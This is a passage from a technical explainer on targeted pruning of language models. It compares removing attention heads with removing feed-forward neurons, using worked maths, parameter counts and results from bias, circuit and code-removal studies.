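# Why MLP layers resist targeted pruning in language models

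## Attention heads, feed-forward blocks and what pruning removes

Targeted pruning removes selected parts of a trained neural network to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Here the networks are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The behaviour might be a social bias, such as a tendency to associate doctors with men and nurses with women, or the word-for-word repetition of training text. Pruning is older than this use, and engineers mostly prune to compress models. They remove parts a model can work without so that it needs less memory and computation, and they consider the result a success if behaviour hardly changes.

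Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The second is the feed-forward block (MLP layer), which processes each position separately through a wide hidden layer.

Researchers who prune models to change their behaviour have mostly targeted attention heads, and early results encouraged them. Michel (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that a large share of the heads in trained models could be removed at test time with little loss in performance, and that some layers needed only one head. Later work looked for harmful heads as well as redundant ones. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, searched for sets of heads whose removal lowers gender bias, and reduced measured bias by up to 40%. *Fewer Heads,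 Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant heads also reduces how much memorised text a model reproduces.

Pruning methods tend to leave feed-forward blocks alone. In *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025) reduce bias by scaling down the weights of selected attention heads. They give the usual reason for avoiding feed-forward blocks, which is that these involve "complex, entangled transformations less amenable to targeted pruning without risking model destabilization", and add that their own interventions on the blocks made models unstable. In an appendix, however, they call the blocks promising targets for reducing bias.

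Entanglement is a claim about how the block computes, while destabilisation is a claim that a cut causes damage beyond the target behaviour, such as a loss of general ability or systematic new errors. A block could be entangled and still survive small cuts, so the size of the cut matters. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) leaves feed-forward pruning out of its experiments, apparently for the same reason, but it is referring to the removal of several whole feed-forward blocks at once, which is poor evidence about the removal of one neuron.

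### Both outputs are sums

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token), and every head and every feed-forward block adds its output to it. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update at layer $l$ as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $m_l$ that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

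A head produces its contribution in three steps. It multiplies the (normalised) stream $x_j$ at each position by a value matrix $W_V^h$. It then takes a weighted average of the results over the current and earlier positions, with weights $A_{ij}^h$ that come from comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at position $j$. Finally it multiplies that average by an output matrix:

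$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \, W_V^h x_j, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_h W_O^h z_i^h$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the sum above is equivalent to the usual textbook form, in which the layer stacks the vectors $z^h$ end to end and multiplies the stack by one large matrix $W_O$. The textbook form looks less separable, but splitting $W_O$ into blocks of columns, one per head, turns the single product into that sum. Stacking just gives a larger, more efficient matrix multiplication.

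The feed-forward block in models such as Llama is a gated one. Mugnaini, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLMs with AMP*, set out its three matrices, which in the notation used here combine as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$ is a smooth function that stays near zero for large negative $t$ and near $t$ for large positive $t$. A neuron is one hidden unit of this block. Neuron $i$ has a row $g_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, a row $u_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ and a column $d_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, so the whole expression comes apart:

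$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Older models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, have no gate. Each neuron's activation is a non-linear function of a single product $w_i \cdot x$ plus a constant, and the sum over neurons has the same form.

Like attention, the feed-forward block outputs a sum of separate terms, so *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and single neurons as the same kind of unit. If anything, a neuron's term is simpler than a head's, because its direction $d_i$ is fixed and the input sets only its length and sign. A head in Llama-2-7B can add any vector from a 128-dimensional subspace, and which one it adds depends on all the earlier positions. Removing one neuron leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged for the same input. Additivity alone therefore cannot explain why heads should be safe to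 prune and neurons dangerous.

"For the same input" is doing a lot of work in that argument. Suppose a cut at layer $q$ removes a vector $u$ from the stream. At the end of the network, after layer $L$, the stream is

$$r'_L = r_L - u + \sum_{l>q} \Delta_l$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the change in layer $l$'s output that follows from the change in its input. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having "a deeply linear structure". An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that this gives very little leverage over interventions: normalisation and the non-linear function in every later feed-forward block make the $\Delta_l$ terms hard to predict from $u$, and attention carries the disturbance to other positions. The objection is right, but it applies to heads as much as to neurons. Any real difference has to come from what the removed vector was carrying and how heavily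 later layers depended on it.

Geometry hints at one difference between attention heads and feed-forward neurons. In Llama-2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each layer has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, which add up to exactly 4,096. The heads could therefore in principle occupy separate subspaces, and Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily do so. The 11,008 neurons in a feed-forward block cannot all have independent directions in 4,096 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. This overlap makes superposition possible, where a block stores more features than it has neurons.

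### Four units of removal

Studies of pruning remove whole layers, heads, neurons or single weights.

"Layer" can mean a full transformer layer, its attention part or its feed-forward block. Setting all of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ to zero removes a feed-forward block, so the residual stream passes that point unchanged.

Fully cutting a head sets its rows of the query, key and value matrices and its columns of $W_O$ to zero. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) does this in GPT-2, whose code stores the matrices transposed, so rows and columns are swapped. With only the query and key weights at zero, the head would spread its attention evenly over all positions and still add a plain average of the values. It contributes nothing only because the value and output weights are zero too. The paper's measurements show the even spread.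 In test sentences that mention one name once and another twice, the removed heads gave the names attention of 0.067 and 0.133 respectively.

Other studies remove a head more simply. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) sets only the head's value matrix to zero, and *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) sets the head's output vector to zero before the stacking step. Both methods remove one term from the sum, but the choice matters in models with grouped-query attention, where, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) notes, several query heads may share one set of keys and values. Zeroing shared value weights would remove every head in the group, so removing a single head requires zeroing its own output.

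To remove neuron $i$ from a gated block, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, set row $i$ of the gate matrix, row $i$ of the up matrix and column $i$ of the down matrix to zero. Zeroing any one of the three would be enough, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(0)=0$ and a product with a zero factor is zero. In GPT-2, which is ungated, Faumi and Sumanathilaka zero the neuron's input weights and its output vector. Only zeroing the output vector is sure to remove the neuron's contribution, because the bias term inside the activation can keep the neuron active after its input weights are zeroed.

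Zeroing a single weight in $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ stops a neuron from affecting one coordinate of the residual stream but leaves its effect on the other 4,095 unchanged.

Terms vary between papers. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses "neuron" for one output dimension inside an attention head, rather than a hidden unit of a feed-forward block. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) removes contiguous groups of hidden units, which are larger than a neuron but smaller than a block. Hossain and colleagues weaken heads instead of removing them, multiplying each head's query, key and value weights by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1. Scaling the values shrinks the head's output by that factor, while scaling queries and keys together multiplies the attention scores by $(1-\alpha)^2$ and so flattens the attention pattern. Their full method then adds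 a short round of fine-tuning (further training). The stability they report therefore applies to heads that are weakened but still present.

### Zeroing, mean replacement and perplexity

Zeroing sets a unit's output to zero. Mean replacement fixes it at its average value over some set of reference texts. To see how they differ, split a neuron's contribution into a constant part and a varying part:

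$$a_i(x)\,d_i = \bar a_i\, d_i + \big(a_i(x)-\bar a_i\big)\, d_i$$

Zeroing a neuron removes both its constant contribution $\bar a_i d_i$ and the part that varies with the input, while mean replacement removes only the varying part. If a neuron's activation is near 2 on almost every token, it carries almost no information about the text. Zeroing it still shifts the stream by about $2d_i$ on those tokens, which gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. Damage after zeroing can therefore overstate how much information a unit carried. Mean replacement avoids this problem, but its results depend on which texts are used to compute the average. Both definitions also apply to a head, with $z^h$ in place of $a_i$.

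The standard gauge of damage is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, Dasu and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity depends on the text, so values from different test sets can't be compared directly.

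On a set of simple children's stories, Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured a perplexity of 11.54 for intact GPT-2. Zeroing 30% of the heads, chosen by the size of their weights, raised it to 23.37, and zeroing 30% of the neurons, chosen the same way, raised it to 74.61. These results fit the claim about feed-forward blocks, but random selection at 30% reversed the order, giving 140.10 for heads and 102.09 for neurons. At 50% and 70%, removing neurons raised perplexity more under both selection methods. The comparison is also uneven because 30% of GPT-2's neurons hold about twice as many weights as 30% of its heads.

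Removing attention heads isn't always safe either. Dasu and colleagues removed tens of thousands of random sets of heads from Llama-2-7B, each set at most a fifth of the total. The median perplexity on their Wikipedia text was 7.9 and the lowest was 6.7, so most sets did little damage, but the worst raised perplexity to 2,544.

### How big the pieces are

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and a feed-forward block 11,008 neurons wide. The attention matrices in each layer are four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, with 67,108,864 parameters in total. The feed-forward block has three 4,096-by-11,008 matrices, with 135,266,304 parameters, about twice as many. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' statement that feed-forward blocks hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

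| Unit | Entries set to zero | Weights per unit | Units in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | all of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ | 135,266,304 | 32 |
| Attention part of a layer | all of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$ | 67,108,864 | 32 |
| Head | 128 rows each of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$; 128 columns of $W_O$ | 2,097,152 | 1,024 |
| Neuron | one row each of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, $W_{\mathrm{up}}$; one column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ | 12,288 | 352,256 |
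| Single weight | one entry | 1 | about 6.5 billion |

Parameters are split more unevenly in Mistral 7B, a 2023 model from Mistral AI. Its 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, so in each layer the query and output matrices have 16,777,216 parameters each, but the key and value matrices have only 4,194,304 each. The attention total is 41,943,040. The feed-forward block is 14,336 neurons wide and has 176,160,768 parameters. An experiment that compares removing one "attention layer" with removing one "MLP layer" therefore removes more than four times as many parameters in the second case.

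A single attention head, however, has far more weights than a single feed-forward neuron. In Llama-2-7B, one head has as many weights as about 171 neurons. The largest set that Martra and colleagues zeroed in Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller Meta model, was 40 neurons. Those neurons have 245,760 weights, slightly fewer than the 262,144 query and output weights of one head in that model.

*Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for size by comparing changes to one feed-forward block's activations with changes to 16 heads, because the block's output in Qwen2.5-3B is 16 times as wide as a single head's. Changing the heads still gave a better balance between refusing too much and sharing too much. However, the comparison does not control for the number of weights, and the intervention adjusts activations without deleting anything.

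Researchers may prefer to prune heads simply because there are far fewer of them to test. Dasu and colleagues needed about 13 minutes on one GPU to measure the bias and perplexity of a single pruned version of Llama-2-7B. At that rate, testing each of the model's 1,024 heads on its own would take a little over nine days, while testing each of its 352,256 neurons would take more than eight years.

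## Why one neuron rarely holds one function

Heads and neurons both add separate terms to the residual stream, so an argument against pruning neurons in particular has to depend on what those terms contain. Neurons are usually described as "entangled", which can mean four different things. A neuron may take part in many features (patterns the model detects in text, such as a plural noun or a French word). A gate may make the neuron's effect depend on the input. Removing several neurons together may do more or less damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Or there may be too many neurons to test. These problems have different consequences for pruning, and most of them affect heads too.

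### Two neurons, then a third feature

Suppose a feed-forward block has only two neurons, with activations $(a_1, a_2)$, and represents one feature by the direction $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and another by $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, -0.6)$. (Activations in a gated block can take either sign.) When the text contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the activations are 0.6 and 0.8. Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Later layers can therefore recover the strength of either feature without interference from the other by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.

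Now delete neuron 1, which sets the first coordinate to zero:

$$\mathbf{u} \to (0,\ 0.8), \qquad \mathbf{v} \to (0,\ -0.6)$$

Deleting neuron 1 removes $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the first feature's squared length and $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the second's. Deleting neuron 2 swaps these percentages, so no deletion removes one feature and leaves the other intact.

The deletion weakens the features and also creates false readings. Text that contains only $\mathbf{u}$ now gives a reading of 0.64 for $\mathbf{u}$, down from 1, and a reading of $-0.48$ for $\mathbf{v}$, which should be zero. Later layers receive this false negative value for $\mathbf{v}$, so a small cut can produce systematic new errors as well as lost ability.

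Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features, as both neurons do here. But two features still fit into two dimensions without overlapping, and someone who knew $\mathbf{u}$ could remove it cleanly by projection, which subtracts a direction instead of deleting a neuron. A third feature, $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$, takes that option away. Its dot products with $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are 0.6 and 0.8, and a different choice of $\mathbf{w}$ would not help, because every vector of length 1 in the plane satisfies

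$$(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u})^2 + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})^2 = 1$$

At least one of the two overlaps must be large. This is an example of superposition, where features outnumber neurons, so some feature directions must overlap. Deleting neuron 1 now removes $\mathbf{w}$ completely, along with as much of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ as before. Subtracting everything along $\mathbf{u}$ also removes 36% of $\mathbf{w}$'s squared length.

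Overlaps this large would cripple a real model, but overlaps in a wide block can be tiny. Two random directions across the 11,008 neurons of a Llama-2-7B block typically have a dot product of about 0.01. Such a block could hold far more than 11,008 features with little interference, as long as few of them occur at once. However, this arrangement makes targeted pruning difficult. A feature spread evenly over the block has less than a hundredth of one percent of its squared length on any one neuron, so deleting that neuron barely weakens it. Deleting a tenth of the neurons weakens it by a tenth, along with every other feature spread the same way.

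There is reason to expect features to be more concentrated than in the worst case, where they are spread evenly across neurons. The block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives training an incentive to align features with individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer this as the likely reason for one of their results. When they looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about a hundred times fewer hidden neurons than coordinates of the block's output.

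Training can also push neurons towards single functions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In these models, the parts that carry out simple tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts. But sparser weights make the models less capable, and the method can't be applied to models that have already finished ordinary training, which are the ones people want to prune.

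Attention heads are polysemantic too. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues) describes both heads and neurons as polysemantic and hard to interpret, and *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) notes that heads often mix several unrelated functions. This is unsurprising, since deleting a neuron removes one output direction, while deleting a head removes a whole subspace. Deleting either therefore requires care, and polysemanticity is a poor reason to prefer deleting heads.

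### Gates change what a neuron does

A neuron in a gated block contributes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\, q\, d$$

to the residual stream, where $p$ and $q$ are the input's dot products with its gate and up rows and $d$ is its output vector. If $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the neuron adds about $1.76\,d$. If $q$ changes to $-1$, it subtracts $1.76\,d$. If $p$ is $-4$, the gate is nearly shut, and even with $q = 1$ the neuron contributes only $-0.07\,d$. The same neuron can push the model towards a prediction on one text, push it away on the next and do almost nothing on a third.

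This makes it easy to compute a misleading localisation score. Suppose a neuron's activation is $1.76$ on half of the test sentences and $-1.76$ on the other half. Its average activation is zero, so a score based on the average would rank the neuron as inactive, even though replacing its activation with that average would change the residual stream on every sentence. Averaging the absolute value avoids this mistake but loses the direction of the effect. Arora and colleagues list each neuron in their circuits with a plus or minus sign, which apparently shows whether its activation is positive or negative, so one neuron can have a different description for each sign.

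A gate can also make a neuron depend on one in an earlier layer. If the earlier neuron supplies most of $p$, deleting it shuts the later neuron's gate, whatever the value of $q$. Deleting the earlier neuron to remove its direct effect on the output therefore also suppresses the later neuron.

Attention also involves multiplication, since a head's attention weights depend on queries and keys that other components help determine. So gating explains why a neuron's effect varies with the input, but not why heads would be safer to remove. Arora and colleagues even suggest that gates may have allowed blocks to represent more features while keeping few neurons active at a time, which would make individual neurons easier to single out. This is a conjecture, and they don't compare gated and ungated versions of the same model.

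### Sets of units don't add up

Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, with activations $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, and a later computation returns $\min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$. Deleting either neuron leaves the result at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. Scoring neurons by deleting them one at a time would therefore rank both at the bottom, and pruning the lowest-ranked neurons would remove the signal.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, studied effects of this sort by swapping activations instead of deleting them. They run a model on a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and on a counterfactual one, "The man said that". Then they rerun the first prompt while chosen components take the values they had on the second. Their bias measure compares the odds of "he" against "she" after the swap ($P'$) with the odds before it ($P$):

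$$\ell = \frac{P'(\text{he})/P'(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})/P(\text{she})} - 1$$

Two components $i$ and $j$ interact if $\ell(\{i,j\}) - \ell(\{i\}) - \ell(\{j\})$ differs from zero.

They report a surprisingly non-linear effect for neurons, "unlike attention heads". In GPT2-small, swapping the single best head gives a score of 0.105 on a set of sentences about occupations, and swapping 40% of the heads raises that only to 0.119. On the prompts about professions, swapping the single best neuron gives 0.037, while swapping a set of at most 15% of the neurons gives 8,655.

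Much of this growth may come from the measure. The ratio of two next-token probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). A set of neurons that shifts this difference by 3 gives $\ell \approx 19$, a shift of 6 gives about 402, and a shift of 9 gives about 8,100. So if the neurons' effects on the logits added up, $\ell$ would grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For GPT2-small, the natural logarithm of $\ell + 1$ is about 3.9, 5.0, 7.2 and 9.1 when the sets contain up to 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 15% of the neurons, which is close to a straight line. This check is rough because the published scores are averages over prompts. The larger GPT2-medium also doesn't follow the pattern.

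Comparing search methods gives better evidence of interactions. If neurons acted independently, choosing those with the largest individual effects would be close to the best strategy. At 15% of the neurons in GPT2-small, that strategy scored 141, while a search that considers all components jointly scored 8,655. At 40% of the heads, the two methods scored 0.114 and 0.119, so neurons interacted more than heads in this model. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, heads interact strongly too. At 40% of the heads, choosing by individual effect scored 0.415 and the joint search scored 2.747. Yan and colleagues' map of pairs in GPT2-small also shows head pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects.

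The comparison has another weakness. Yan and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the block's output after $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. GPT2-small has 768 of these per layer, compared with 3,072 hidden units, and each coordinate mixes contributions from all the hidden units. For heads, they swapped only the attention weights and left the values unchanged, which is a milder intervention. The experiment shows that ranking components one at a time can fail badly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether hidden neurons are harder to separate than heads.

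*CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures interactions between attention heads and slices of feed-forward blocks on a common scale, with the aim of compressing models. It divides Llama-3.1-8B into 768 units, of which 256 are groups of query heads that share keys and values and 512 are feed-forward slices. If the slices are equal, each layer has 16 of them, with 896 neurons each.

Their starting point is that small changes to the logits do damage in proportion to roughly the square of the change, where damage means the distance between the pruned model's next-token probabilities and the original's. If removing one unit shifts the logits by $\delta_1$ and removing another shifts them by $\delta_2$, then, leaving out a weighting by token probability, the joint damage is proportional to

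$$\lVert \delta_1 + \delta_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta_2 \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2$$

Two equal logit shifts do four times the damage of one if they point in the same direction, and cancel if they point in opposite directions. Gong and colleagues remove each unit once, record how the logits change, and use those 768 runs to compute the cross term for all 294,528 pairs.

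Some units look unimportant alone but have strong cross terms with many others. Gong and colleagues call a unit a bridge if it falls in the lowest 40% for individual damage and the highest 40% for the total size of its cross terms. Llama-3.1-8B has 87 bridges. To test whether bridges matter, the team removed them from five models. For comparison, they made a second version of each model by removing weakly connected units instead, matched one by one to the bridges for individual damage, type and size. They then pruned both versions further to the same total. Removing bridges gave worse results in 19 of 20 comparisons of ability, by up to 23.7 percentage points.

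The matching makes this convincing evidence that individual scores miss something. But the evidence concerns large slices and groups of heads, and an result for a slice of 896 neurons can hide a lot of variation among them. The method also misses pairs that back each other up perfectly, because removing either one alone doesn't change the logits, so the estimated cross term is zero and removing both looks harmless.

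The cross terms are not specific to feed-forward blocks either. In five language models, the average term between an attention unit and a feed-forward unit was 0.74 to 0.98 times as strong as the average within each type. When Gong and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with a 20% target, attention units made up 38% of the units removed if interactions were ignored, but only 2% if interactions were given full weight. Including interactions made cutting attention look much more damaging per parameter removed. The 2% is not a recommendation, because an intermediate weight predicted the damage better than either extreme on most models. Still, if the entanglement claim were right, we would expect attention's share to rise when interactions were included, and it fell.

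### Too many candidates

The size of feed-forward blocks becomes a bigger problem when components interact, because they must then be tested in combination. The attention heads of Llama-2-7B form 523,776 pairs, which would take about six days to test at one pair per second. The model's neurons form about 62 billion pairs, which would take nearly 2,000 years. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that the number of sets to search grows as $N^S$ for sets of up to a fixed size $S$ drawn from $N$ components, and exponentially in $N$ if the set is a fixed share of the model.

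A gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change in each unit, and it does this for all units at once, so researchers don't have to test them one by one. On GPT2-medium, Yan and colleagues needed over 17 hours to score 24,576 output coordinates individually, while their joint search by gradient descent took about four minutes. The method that Arora and colleagues use scores every neuron for a given input with a single backward pass (the computation that produces gradients). Compute time was a reasonable excuse for studying only attention heads when each score needed its own run of the model, but it is a much weaker one now.

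Some irrelevant units will still pass a test by chance. If one in a thousand does, the test gives about one false hit among the attention heads of Llama-2-7B and about 350 among its neurons, which is more than many studies would want to prune in total. The risk is greater with small test sets, and bias tests are often small. The version of WinoGender that Yan and colleagues use, which tests how pronouns affect a model's reading of occupations, has 44 examples. They also found that about half of all components raised their measure and the other half lowered it, so pruning false hits could easily work against the intended change.

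The larger number of feed-forward components can also distort a direct comparison with attention heads. When Yan and colleagues pooled a model's heads and feed-forward output coordinates, their search chose almost only feed-forward components. It chose a mix of the two only after they treated each whole feed-forward block as one component. In LLaMA-13B, on a task that involves small sums with named variables, the best set of ten then had eight heads and two feed-forward blocks.

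### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

If functions were thoroughly mixed together, every behaviour would need most of the network. Haider and colleagues tested this by pruning GPT-2 down to the parts that three simple behaviours require. The first is identifying who receives something. For example, after a sentence about Juana and Kristi, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The second is matching a pronoun to a name, such as "he" to "Evan". The third is completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

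Their method gives each head, block and neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and replaces the unit's activation with

$$m\, h^{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\, h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

where the corrupted activation comes from a similar prompt with a different answer. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's output intact while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible to zero. The heads and hidden neurons that survived, with layers numbered from 0, were these:

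| Layer | Recipient: heads | Recipient: neurons | Pronoun: heads | Pronoun: neurons | Later year: heads | Later year: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2,120 | 9 | 1,682 | 3 | 895 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,588 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 569 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1,054 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,513 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,495 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 555 | 1 | 0 |
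| 8 | 0 | 1,454 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 382 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 481 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 619 |
| 11 | 0 | 1,565 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| Total | 34 of 144 | 9,735 of 36,864 | 32 of 144 | 3,291 of 36,864 | 9 of 144 | 3,366 of 36,864 |

The pruned models still answered at least 95% of the test items correctly. They kept 22% of the heads but only 9% of the neurons for the pronoun task, while for the other two tasks they kept similar shares of heads and neurons. By this test, neurons are at least as easy to prune as heads. But even a behaviour as simple as choosing between "he" and "she" involved more than 3,000 neurons.

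GPT-2 may still need some of the neurons that the table counts as pruned. A masked neuron still supplies its activation from the corrupted prompt, which shares its grammar and most of its words with the original prompt. A neuron that performs the same essential function on both prompts can therefore count as pruned while still performing that function, whereas setting it to zero would stop it from doing so.

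Arora and colleagues found far smaller sets. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is", and measured the model's preference for the right verb form. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on 40 others. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the preference was almost the same as in the full model. When they set only those 200 to their average values, it almost disappeared. Those 200 are about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons.

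By contrast, Haider and colleagues' circuit for pronouns in Llama 3.1 8B keeps about 19% of the hidden neurons, or some 88,000. The tasks differ, and Haider and colleagues also try to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas Arora and colleagues preserve only the gap between two verb forms and leave attention untouched. Switching off a single preference requires the kind of set Arora and colleagues found, which is encouraging for targeted pruning.

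Changing a single neuron can also change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues gave a version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced the answer to the Dallas question to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. For most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

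None of these tests checked what else the neurons do. If the 200 agreement neurons also help with tense or counting, the agreement test would not reveal it, and pruning them would cause unmeasured damage. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post that replicates the work on weight-sparse models, warns that searching for the smallest set that still performs a task can give a misleading account of how the model performs it. Its evidence comes from a different kind of model and a different search method, but the risk applies wherever researchers reward small sets.

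### Removing a skill by cutting neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did check for damage elsewhere. They tried to remove the ability to write computer code from several models while keeping general language ability. For each neuron $n$ they computed its average absolute activation, $I$, on a set of code and on a set of general text, and took the ratio:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(\text{code},\, n)}{I(\text{general text},\, n) + \epsilon}$$

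The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They zeroed the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recomputed all scores on the damaged model, and repeated the process. Recomputing helps because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of a removed part.

In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, pruning could cut accuracy on code by about 35% with a drop of 5% on general text, or by about 80% with a drop of 20%. A repeat of the experiment on attention removed single output dimensions inside heads. The table gives the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text for each kind of pruning, in percentage points.

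| Model | Gap from cutting feed-forward neurons | Gap from cutting single dimensions inside heads |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons were the more selective of the two targets in three of the four models and about equally selective in the fourth. Removing whole heads, the preferred method for reducing bias, worked less well than either. This contradicts the entanglement claim more directly than the other evidence here, because the experiment measures the selectivity of both heads and neurons on the same task.

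Polysemantic neurons are less of an obstacle to this kind of pruning than the two-neuron example might suggest. A skill as broad as coding involves thousands of features. A neuron that responds to both Python indentation and closing brackets in web pages is polysemantic, but it is safe to cut if the aim is to remove every kind of code. The method only needs neurons whose functions should mostly all be removed or mostly all be kept. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, the two abilities were harder to separate. Removing a social bias may be closer to the Python case, since a model also needs to represent gender to get its pronouns right.

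The models in these experiments all have ungated blocks, so the results may not apply to gated models such as Llama. The cuts were also large, with each step removing 2% of the neurons, or over 10,000 in OPT-6.7B. They also harmed performance on general text, where perplexity had doubled by the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold.

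## How removing neurons disturbs the rest of the network

Every later layer reads the residual stream, so removing neurons also changes the output of unpruned components. The stream loses what the neurons added, normalisation rescales what is left, and later heads and feed-forward blocks receive inputs unlike those in training. The damage depends on how the neurons are removed, any repair that follows, and how later components respond.

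### From a neuron to a later head

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and a neuron has the output vector $d = (2, 0)$. Its activations on three tokens are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The activations barely vary, but the neuron adds about $(4, 0)$ to the stream at each token.

| Activation | Neuron adds | Shift after zeroing | Shift after mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | (3.8, 0) | (−3.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
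| 2.0 | (4.0, 0) | (−4.0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2.1 | (4.2, 0) | (−4.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |

Zeroing moves all three tokens a long way in the same direction. Mean replacement keeps adding $(4, 0)$ everywhere, so no token moves by more than 0.2. In general, the average squared shift is

$$\big(\bar a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a)\big)\lVert d\rVert^2 \ \text{ for zeroing}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(a)\,\lVert d\rVert^2 \ \text{ for mean replacement,}$$

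which here gives about 16.03 and 0.03.

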